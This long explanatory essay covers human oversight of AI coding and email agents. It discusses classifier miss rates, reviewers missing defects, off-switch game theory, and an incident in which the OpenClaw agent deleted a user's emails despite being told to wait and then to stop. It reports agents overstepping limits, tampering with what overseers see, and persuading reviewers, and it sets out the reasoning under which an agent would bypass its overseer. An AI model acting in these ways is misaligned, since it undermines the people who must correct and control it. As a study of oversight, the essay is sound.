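When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and Claude asked the user what to do next. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present.

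These rules bring the user back in only after the classifier has rejected a command. If it wrongly allows one, no one is alerted, just as Waymo's remote workers are not alerted when a car's software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The engineers tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

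### Ten dangerous commands among 10,000

A reviewer can fail by letting a dangerous command through or by stopping a harmless one. To compare the two errors, suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the full classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. It blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. The rates for people come from the later study of testers.

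| Reviewer | Dangerous commands let through | Harmless commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| Average tester | 8.6 | Not reported |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 9.5 | Not reported |
| Classifier, first stage only | 0.7 | 849 |
| Classifier, both stages | 1.7 | 40 |

The second stage removes about 800 needless stops and lets through one additional dangerous command. That trade seems reasonable if the worst outcome is an afternoon of lost work, but not if the command could delete a hospital's records.

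Only about one in six commands the classifier blocks would be dangerous. Most of the needless blocks do little harm, because the agent tries again without interrupting the user. But they still count toward the limit of 20, so a very long session could return to manual approval after about 5,000 commands, even if all of them were harmless.

No false-alarm rate is available for the testers, but Claude Code users refuse about 3 percent of prompts, which suggests a rough upper limit of 300 false alarms in this example. It is an upper limit because some refusals would be for good reasons, such as wanting the agent to take a different approach. A very careful person might let through only one dangerous command, but would need almost 14 hours to read all 10,000 prompts at five seconds each.

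The figure of 1.7 is imprecise because the 17 percent miss rate behind it comes from only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The classifier has also changed since those tests. At the same rates, if a company's agents issued a million commands a day, the classifier would let through about 170 dangerous ones, so the company would still need to limit in advance what its agents can reach.

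### Code that passes its tests but is wrong

The classifier is meant to stop harmful actions, not to find mistakes in the code. If an agent writes a faulty billing program, the classifier doesn't review it, because the agent is editing files inside the project. Somebody still has to check whether the program works.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this by giving 36 participants six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should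 then be zero.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 65 of the tasks, they did some checking beyond what the researchers required, but their checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 tasks. In five of those 35, participants saw the evidence and did not realize what it meant.

Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed it. Time was a better indicator, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Success rates ranged from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest.

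Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had performed. Participants then fixed 51 percent of the hidden defects, up from 28 percent. They checked about as often as before but targeted their checks better. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

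The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on some of the same weak evidence. They often treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, assumed the agent had followed its plan, and skimmed the rest. Some simply trusted the agent when the technology was unfamiliar. They took these shortcuts because code that somebody else wrote is slow to read, agents produce a lot of it, and each correction may require another full review.

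The developers did not take these shortcuts everywhere. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Checking less is sensible when mistakes do little harm, but the experiment suggests that people are poor judges of whether they have checked enough.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

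Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by damaging the abilities the job requires. They apply Bainbridge's point about fading skills and the out-of-the-loop problem to AI agents, and add that a stream of routine approvals encourages quick, automatic decisions.

They also warn of a feedback loop like the one in which air traffic controllers' careless acceptances help retrain their software. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can reward those qualities over correct work, making the next model's mistakes harder to notice.

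The evidence is better for fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. The drop among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session, so a break might have reversed it. For longer-term effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on people's own reports and on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures whether months of supervising agents make someone worse at catching errors.

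*Looks Fine to Me* offers a small test of this. Participants with more experience of AI agents fixed hidden defects about as well as those with less, but the study was too small to rule out a gradual decline. Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, so losing that skill would probably leave more defects unfixed.

The strongest reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people can adapt by concentrating on plans and results, rather than staying alert to every step, while better tools handle the routine checks. Users often reject plans, which suggests that some of this is already happening. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary, and their proposals include automated checks. But they doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents improve, and they argue that no interface can make up for exhausting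 working conditions or a poorly qualified overseer.

The reply is convincing for approval prompts, which people handle badly and a classifier seems to handle better, but less so for judging the finished work, where the overseer's own knowledge still matters. Automatic review could even worsen the loss of practice. A user who has not read a command all day may suddenly have to take over after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, probably when the situation is most confusing.

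Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest would help with this, such as regular work without AI, scheduled breaks and reviewing related actions as a batch. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. The improvement in the second half of *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that showing people what they missed can help, at least for the next few tasks. Planted errors also give an employer a record of each worker's failures, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could use such monitoring to judge performance.

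### Who answers for a command that no person saw?

Suppose an employee asks Claude Code to clean up some proposed changes, and the agent runs a command that overwrites two days of a colleague's work. The classifier allows the command because it treats the request as permission. The employee never sees the command, so it would be odd to say they approved it.

Anthropic's contract with individual subscribers puts nearly all the responsibility on the user. Under the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which apply to Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, users are responsible for "all Actions" that the service takes on their behalf, and should not rely on those actions without independently confirming their accuracy. Anthropic limits its total liability to $100 or the previous six months' fees, whichever is greater, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. Users must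 also cover Anthropic's losses from claims arising from their use of the service. Some of these limits may not apply in every jurisdiction.

Businesses have a different contract with a similar result. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where human review is appropriate. Anthropic's liability is generally limited to the previous 12 months' fees and excludes lost data, which is what the colleague in the example suffered. Anthropic promises to defend business customers only against certain third-party claims about intellectual property.

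The responsibility and liability clauses in the two contracts make no exception for actions that Anthropic's classifier approved. The consumer terms took effect ten months before automatic review became the default. Under those terms, users are supposed to confirm actions independently, but the default setting removes the prompt where they could have done so before the agent acts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. To follow that advice, users have to recognize that a task is risky before they know which commands the agent will run.

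These contracts divide the losses between Anthropic and its customers, but they don't settle who ought to explain the mistake or prevent the next one. The employee should be held responsible for a careless instruction and for leaving the agent unattended on an obviously dangerous task.

The employer has more control over what the agent can damage. Administrators can require manual approval or turn off automatic review. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, an organization can tell the classifier which code repositories and websites to trust, and can set rules that block an action or require a prompt before the classifier considers it. The employer would bear most of the blame if it listed a public site as trusted and the agent then published confidential code there, or if it gave the agent access to systems that the task didn't require.

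Anthropic has the most control over the classifier. It wrote the standard rules, chose the default and knows from its own tests that the classifier often mistakes a vague request for consent. It can also correct an error for every customer at once. It should therefore have to explain serious misses and publish up-to-date miss rates, even where its contracts protect it from paying for them. Uber similarly relied on a test operator who knew less than the company did about how often the safeguard failed.

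If a log records a command only as "approved," a manager may assume that the employee read and approved it. The log needs to distinguish a person's approval from the classifier's, or the employee could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision that no human made.

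## An email agent that did not stop when told

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent to go through her email inbox and suggest what to delete. She told it to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway and continued while she messaged it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer it was working on and shut the agent down.

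The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that Yue had installed on a Mac mini and instructed through a chat app. Coding agents such as Claude Code usually check a risky command with an approval prompt or a classifier before running it. As far as Yue's posts show, her agent's only safeguard was her written instruction.

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot of the chat. Yue had asked the agent for suggestions and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The screenshot shows the agent running commands to search the inbox and move old emails to the trash. One command contained a note with the words "nuclear option," and another note was a reminder to keep looping until everything old was gone. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She ordered it to stop three times over the next three minutes, but it kept running commands. Windows Central's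 *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she ended the run by killing all the processes on the Mac mini, after the agent had deleted a large part of her inbox.

The account rests on Yue's own posts. PC Gamer (2026) allowed that none of it might be real, because it seemed odd that she never sent "stop" by itself. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails, which is a more cautious account of the damage than Windows Central's. The story is still credible, because OpenClaw's code explains why her messages failed and a later experiment reproduced the loss of her instruction.

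### How the instruction disappeared

Yue blamed *compaction*. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session nears that limit, the software around the model replaces the conversation so far with a summary. Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she reported that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

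Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on this incident. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it not to act until they told it to. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterward in 30 of them.

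The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, but in those 13 the agent had just read an order not to delete emails. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the job to deleting promotional and spam emails, which may explain why the reminder sometimes failed. These rates are rough because the sessions used one model and only 20 random starting points, each continued with five different phrases.

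In a wider set of tests, the summaries kept an average of 17 percent of such instructions. In one set of conversations, they kept about 90 percent when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as it grew. Testing an agent on a small inbox, even for weeks, therefore shows very little about how it will treat a large one.

Compaction software is designed to keep the task going, so it preserves the goal, the current state of the work and the next steps. It can do this without keeping an order to hold off. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found the same pattern in records of real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Yet for models with very large context windows, forcing compaction earlier or later barely changed their scores on standard tasks.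 A developer who measures only task completion will not see that an agent is losing its restrictions.

Wang and colleagues propose copying such instructions out of the conversation and attaching them to every summary. In their controlled tests, this kept over 90 percent of the instructions, and models then chose the compliant option between 93 and 96 percent of the time. That would be good enough for a preference about writing style, but an agent that breaks a rule against deleting things about one time in 20 still needs something else to stop it.

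### A request to stop and a stop that works

A stop *request* is text for the model to read, so it works only if it reaches the model in time and the model complies. A stop *command* goes to the software or machine running the model and cancels the work whatever the model does.

Yue had one chat box for both commands and conversation. OpenClaw treated a message as a command only if it matched an entry on a short list, and handled everything else as conversation. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, shows that the list previously contained "stop," "esc," "abort," "wait," "exit" and "interrupt." The entire message had to be one of these words or the typed command "/stop." Someone pointed out to Yue on X that "stop" alone would have worked.

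On 25 February, two days after Yue's post, OpenClaw (2026) released a version with a longer list. Assuming Yue was running a recent version, her four messages compare as follows.

| Yue's message | Stop command at the time? | Stop command after the update? |
|---|---|---|
| "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
| "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
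| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The model may not have read these messages while it was deleting. OpenClaw's documentation from January 2026 described a default setting that held any message arriving during a run and delivered it after the run ended. If Yue kept that default, the agent did not ignore her messages, because they were still in a queue. She has not published her settings, so the model may instead have read some of the messages and carried on.

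The default has since changed so that a message reaches the model at the next pause between steps, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*. This makes it easier to redirect an agent, but a command already running normally finishes first, and a single command can loop through a whole inbox. The same page warns that a stop request in ordinary language does not confirm that the work has stopped. OpenClaw handles a recognized stop command separately, cancelling the run and reporting the result.

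The longer list is an improvement, but users must still type an exact phrase. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists 20 in English. It omits "stop deleting my emails" and "wait," which had worked in February. People watching their email disappear will type whatever comes to mind, so a stop control should not require them to remember a phrase. OpenClaw's browser interface already had a Stop button, which would have avoided the problem, but Yue was using a chat app on her phone. For a process the agent has left running in the background, the page's instructions are to ask the agent to end it, so stopping it again depends on the agent complying.

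Killing the processes on the Mac mini depended least on the agent's cooperation, but it took Yue the longest because she had to get to the machine. She had noticed the problem and judged it correctly by 6:01, but the timing condition was not met because she did not have enough time to act.

### Why an agent would let a person decide

A stop command also has to work when the agent resists it. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal afterward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

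*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have an incentive not to disable its off switch. In the game, a robot is considering a single action. Its goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain whether the action would help or harm her. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to either allow the action or switch it off.

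*U* is the value of the action to the person, and it is negative if the action harms her. Switching off has a value of zero. *E* is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

- Acting at once is worth *E[U]*.
- Switching off is worth *0*.
- Asking a person who always judges correctly is worth *E[max(U, 0)]*.

A perfect overseer allows helpful actions and blocks harmful ones, so asking yields *max(U, 0)*, which is *U* when *U* is positive and zero otherwise. This is always at least as large as both *U* and zero, so asking is never worth less than acting or switching off. If the action could either help or harm by the robot's estimate, asking is strictly better. The robot then has an incentive to keep the switch working, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

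Suppose an action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.8 and −30 with a probability of 0.2.

| Choice | From the good outcome | From the bad outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a perfect overseer | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Ask an overseer who passes 97% of good actions and stops 14% of bad ones | 7.76 | −5.16 | 2.6 |

The overseer in the last row is roughly like the people who approve commands from coding agents. Asking her is worth only 0.6 more than acting at once. If waiting for her answer reduces the value of asking by more than 0.6, perhaps because the last train seats are selling out, a robot that acts only in her interests will not ask. It would wait for the perfect overseer's answer unless the delay reduced that value by more than 6.

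In this example the overseer's skill affects the result as follows:

*gain from asking = 6 × share of bad actions stopped − 8 × share of good actions stopped*

The 6 is the expected harm she could prevent (0.2 × 30), and the 8 is the expected benefit she could block by mistake (0.8 × 10). If she gets tired and stops only 5 percent of bad actions, the gain falls to 0.06. If she stops less than 4 percent, asking her does more harm than good even if she answers instantly.

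Whether the robot should ask also depends on its confidence. If it is 98 percent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.2 and asking the same overseer is worth 8.99, so it should bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this conclusion with the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a very young child on the way to preschool. A car that let such a passenger switch it off would be less safe, not more. But the same reasoning is dangerous if the robot overestimates its own judgment or underestimates that of an adult passenger.

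They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*:

*gain from asking = σ² × r − |μ| × c*

Here *r* measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the real value of the action, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should ask when it is uncertain and she is perceptive, but not when it is confident and she is erratic. Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because that would make it much less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

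### What the game assumes

In the game, the robot's only goal is the person's good. It can learn what she wants only from her, it loses nothing by asking, and the game lasts one round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. For instance, if the robot could learn her wishes in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn them that way, and then decide for itself.

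Later work has mostly examined what happens when one of the original game's assumptions fails. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reconsiders how the game represents human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the robot's choice as a signal to the human and proves that when human reasoning is limited, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch, which supports the original argument. Other papers have relaxed the assumptions that the robot loses nothing by asking and that it wants exactly the same thing as the person.

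The most damaging objection is that the original game assumes the person knows everything that matters about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops this assumption and illustrates the result with a program that deletes files. The user's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which.

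| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has written. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average across the two versions. The older code can at worst fail harmlessly, so the assistant does better by running it without asking and asking only about the newer code. The user then knows that any question is about the newer code, and she agrees only if she has version 2.0. This raises the average to 1.75.

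So an assistant that shares the user's goals completely can still have a good reason to bypass a perfectly rational user. Giving the user more information doesn't always help. Garber and colleagues found cases in which the assistant asks a better-informed user less often. But they also prove that if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, the user can safely make every decision. In the example, a prompt that said which version the code was for would be enough. This is a good reason for approval prompts to show what the agent has observed as well as the action it proposes.

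The game largely doesn't cover Yue's case. The robot in the game calculates what a person would want and remembers that it can ask her, whereas Yue's agent worked from the text it had, which no longer included the instruction to ask. The closest parallel is with overconfidence, because a summary that describes the job as deleting spam leaves no doubt about what the user wants. But the game also assumes that the person's answer reaches the robot. If Yue's messages were stuck in a queue, no amount of uncertainty would have helped.

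### What agents learn from being stopped and rated

An agent that learns from experience can draw the wrong lesson from being stopped. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward for each room it cleans, and the staff often switch it off in one corridor because it gets in their way. It may learn to avoid that corridor, or to avoid the staff.

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to make agents *safely interruptible*, so that interruptions do not distort what they learn. They treated an interruption as something outside the task that temporarily forces the agent to behave differently. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods can still find the best way to do the task without interruptions, provided there are limits on how often interruptions happen. These are "off-policy" methods, which can learn the value of one course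 of action while following another. With such a method, the cleaning robot would still value the corridor correctly even though it rarely gets to finish there. This keeps interruptions from teaching the robot to avoid the corridor, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to cooperate when someone uses the switch.

Human ratings can distort learning in a different way. Developers use human feedback to train many language models, making behavior that people rate highly more common. Raters can judge only what they see, so if a program fails and the agent hides the error message, they may score the program as highly as one that works. Garber and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Lang and others found that such training can produce AI systems that deceptively hide flaws in their work. In another 2024 paper, Emmons and others found that even an agent that shares a person's goals can have an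 incentive to tamper with what the person observes.

In the earlier example, asking gains nothing once the overseer stops 4 percent of bad actions or fewer. An agent that learns to make bad actions look good reduces the share the overseer stops, which weakens the agent's own reason to ask. The overseer sees only that the agent's requests have become easier to approve. The two papers study incentives and do not establish how often agents in ordinary use behave this way.

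### Setting the limits in advance

Someone has to pay attention while the agent works, whether to answer its requests for approval or to stop it. People can instead decide beforehand what the agent may do. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend this approach on philosophical grounds, arguing that checking every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing its overall record catches some harms only after they have happened.

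Their main example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a research-group leader, processing dozens of items an hour. Before it starts, she writes down what they call a *normative agenda*. The agenda has four kinds of content, illustrated here with invented entries:

- the purposes of the work, such as answering routine messages and scheduling meetings
- the boundaries of the agent's authority, such as never sending a manuscript to a journalist
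- considerations for cases that no rule settles, such as the importance of making time for students
- escalation triggers, which are conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her, such as an unfamiliar request from a funder

The agent then works within the agenda. She later inspects what it did, revises the agenda and lets the agent continue. Real-time oversight still happens, but mainly when one of the triggers occurs.

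Yue had also decided in advance what her agent could do. But Baum and colleagues regard an agenda that no mechanism enforces as a statement of intent, and by that standard her instruction was not oversight. They describe three kinds of mechanism: training that makes the agent responsive to the agenda, restrictions in the agent's software, and external barriers such as a sandbox, which confines a program to a closed area of the computer. *Advance limits* are bounds on what an agent may do, set before it acts and enforced by something other than its own compliance. This definition excludes training, and the inbox incident is a good reason to exclude it.

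Several limits set in advance would have protected Yue's inbox. The simplest was to let the agent read her email but not delete it. She had asked only for suggestions, so the agent didn't need to delete anything. The mail tool could also have required her to confirm the list in a separate window before any deletion, or capped the number of deletions. If the agent was deleting two emails a second (an invented figure), it deleted 360 in the three minutes between her first message and her last. A cap of 20 would have saved 340 of them even if she had noticed nothing. Compaction cannot remove these limits because they are not part of the conversation.

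### What the limits miss

People can set limits only against problems they have thought of. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the secretary agent declines meetings for a week, and each refusal is reasonable because the time was taken or the topic was minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them. The group leader finds that her agent has been neglecting the people she is supposed to supervise, a problem that a limit on any single refusal would not have caught.

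Baum and colleagues accept that no agenda can be complete, so they want people to inspect the record and revise the agenda repeatedly. This is sensible when mistakes are small and the work goes on for months. The students who missed a week of supervision can get an apology and an extra meeting. Repeated revision helps much less with an inbox, because an agent could empty it in one evening, before anyone inspects the record. Irreversible actions therefore need strict limits from the start, and the agenda can be looser where a later correction still helps.

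An escalation trigger could catch some patterns earlier, for example by alerting the group leader when the agent turns down more than half of her students' requests. But she would have to suspect the problem before she could write the trigger. And when the trigger fires, the decision goes back to someone who has not been following the work, as Bainbridge described happening to plant operators.

Limits can also be so tight that people remove them. A read-only agent can't clean up an inbox, and a user tired of deleting emails by hand will eventually let the agent do it. Many Claude Code users had already replaced approval prompts with very broad permissions. A cap or a delay is more likely to last than a ban, because it lets the agent do the job while limiting the damage it can do.

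Baum and colleagues warn that written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control, since a company could produce both without changing what its agent does. They argue that their requirements make this easier to recognize, though they do not claim to prevent it. They also concede that the method takes a lot of the overseer's time and will fail if nobody supports her. They conclude that people should not yet deploy a high-risk agent if the available technology cannot make it follow and report on its agenda. Under that principle, OpenClaw would not have had access to the delete function in Yue's real inbox, at least until it could retain her instruction through compaction.

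### Who answers for the limits

If oversight happens before the agent acts, people will later have to justify a decision made before it acted. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets the agenda must answer for harm that falls within her role, even if she did nothing wrong, because she could have taken precautions earlier. They call this *strict moral answerability*, a duty to explain and justify that is different from deserving blame. If her agenda was reasonable, she owes the injured person an account but does not deserve blame. If she wrote the agenda carelessly or never inspected the results, she may deserve blame too. If the software failed to follow a reasonable agenda, the provider has to answer for the harm.

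Several people can owe a full explanation for the same harm. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to divide up, so the provider's failure does not reduce what the user has to explain. Somebody always owes an explanation, which closes that part of the responsibility gap, but they leave open who should pay.

On this account, both Yue and OpenClaw's developers contributed to the failure. Yue gave an agent the power to delete when she wanted only suggestions, and she relied on a test inbox that was too small to show the problem. She called it a "rookie mistake" and admitted that weeks of success had made her overconfident. The developers' software could drop a user's restriction without notifying her, and it recognized only six words as an order to stop. They changed the stop phrases within two days, which was useful but did not address the lost instruction.

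The public reaction was less balanced. PC Gamer remarked that this was not the kind of mistake one wants from a director of AI safety. The joke is fair, but it suggests how easily a duty to explain turns into blame, especially when the person who set the limits is publicly known by name and job title. Most people who install such an agent know far less than Yue about how it works. They cannot inspect the summaries it writes for itself, and they would reasonably assume that it remembers what they told it. If the law or public opinion treated every user as having set the agent's limits, many users would become moral crumple zones. Developers should bear more of the responsibility because they choose the default limits.

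Outsiders have difficulty checking what developers have provided. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe a "reduced-supervision paradox": an agent is more valuable when its user watches it less, but the user then depends more on the software around the agent to restrain it and record what it did. They examined 63 public documents about AI agents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks) and noted which functions each made clearly visible.

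| Function | Documents in which it was clearly visible |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can halt an action | 6 |
| Whether the check on the result is independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How someone can challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were rich in technical detail, so the sample does not represent the whole field. The counts also leave out any controls that companies have but did not describe. Even so, the imbalance is large, and it matches Yue's experience. She could read each command on her phone as it ran, but she had no way to stop what the agent was doing to her inbox.

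Shi and DiFranzo want to be able to trace each important action from the permission behind it to any later repair or complaint. Some designs make even the first step difficult. By default, OpenClaw lets a second person in a shared chat send guidance to an agent that is already working for somebody else. The agent keeps the first person's permissions, so the second person can influence actions they would not be allowed to order themselves. The software does not attribute the resulting actions to either person's messages, so if the agent deletes the wrong files, the record will show whose permissions it used but not whose message led to the deletion.

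The loss of Yue's emails may also have affected other people, such as a colleague still waiting for an answer to a question. That colleague had no part in setting the agent's limits and would have no way of knowing that an agent had deleted the message. Under Baum and colleagues' account, the colleague may be entitled to an explanation, but someone would first have to tell them about the deletion.

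## Checking a model's work when the model supplies the evidence

Summer Yue could see her emails disappearing, so she knew something was wrong. A person who reviews a model's analysis may get no such sign, because the figures, the reasoning and the reply to every objection can all come from the model. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick studied management consultants in this position. GPT-4 produced more and more arguments for its recommendations when the consultants questioned them.

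### The consultants who challenged GPT-4

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and four colleagues describe the study in the paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. The participants, who worked for Boston Consulting Group, used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies into three classical types. Appeals to credibility included apologizing for an error while treating it as minor. Appeals to logic included precise-looking figures that supported the original conclusion, and appeals to emotion included flattery and the use of "we."

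GPT-4's replies escalated as the consultant kept questioning it. At first, it added statistics to support its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologized, praised the consultant and promised to be more transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, it used a growing mix of all three types. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes this as being "persuasion bombed" and warns that large amounts of unrequested data could lead experts to override their own judgment.

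Walsh counts 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the total sample at 244. The 72 may be those among the 244 who questioned the model, in which case about 70 percent of the consultants never did.

The classification covers only what GPT-4 wrote, so it does not measure how often those responses led a consultant to accept a bad recommendation. Persuasion is also hard to separate from a direct answer, because many of the consultants' prompts asked for clarification or justification, and a model asked to justify its answer will give arguments for it. Downes (2026) doubts that the task had a single correct answer. If several brands were reasonable choices, GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to stick to one.

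Downes also objects that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now very old. Some later models have the opposite fault and abandon their answers too easily. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), GPT-4.1 gave up its answer in 36 percent of cases when a user rebutted it in conversation, but in only 27 percent when it compared the two positions as a neutral judge. GPT-4o-mini gave up its answer more often as a judge. A rebuttal's length may have mattered more than the quality of its reasoning.

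A model's reaction to a challenge is poor evidence of whether it was right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer challenges them all. The model abandons 10 of the wrong answers and 28 of the right ones. Of the 62 answers it still defends, 10 are wrong, so the error rate has fallen only from 20 to about 16 percent. The reviewer would learn much more by checking a few of the answers against another source.

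### How persuasive are newer models?

Until recently, there was little evidence that models argue better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that compared the two directly and found almost no difference on average, although the results varied widely.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and a clear advantage for more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion 8.3 percentage points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. In a separate experiment,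 AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This is a bad sign for reviewers, who have to check whatever the model sends them. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that, in related research, the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate.

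These experiments did not test overseers. The participants were giving opinions on political questions, which have no agreed correct answers, and nobody had asked them to find mistakes. In the British experiments, the AI was also instructed to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues mention auditors as people whom a persuasive model might mislead. Auditors might be harder to persuade than members of the public if they have access to the original documents, but easier if they depend on the model for the facts.

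*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) examines persuasion that no one asked for, which is closer to what the consultants experienced. But its conversations are synthetic, so it can't show whether such persuasion changes human reviewers' decisions. To test this directly, researchers could plant errors in a model's work and give it to two groups of reviewers with the same documents, letting only one group question the model. If that group caught fewer errors, questioning the model would be making their reviews worse.

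### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes how scientists in a computational biology laboratory check the work of AI agents. Passi also co-wrote the interview study with developers and the paper on how oversight degrades the overseer, so the three publications are not entirely independent evidence. The scientists give agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary laboratory tasks and judge whether the agents used an acceptable method. The report examines three practices: auditing a finished run, monitoring a run in progress, and steering the agent before it starts.

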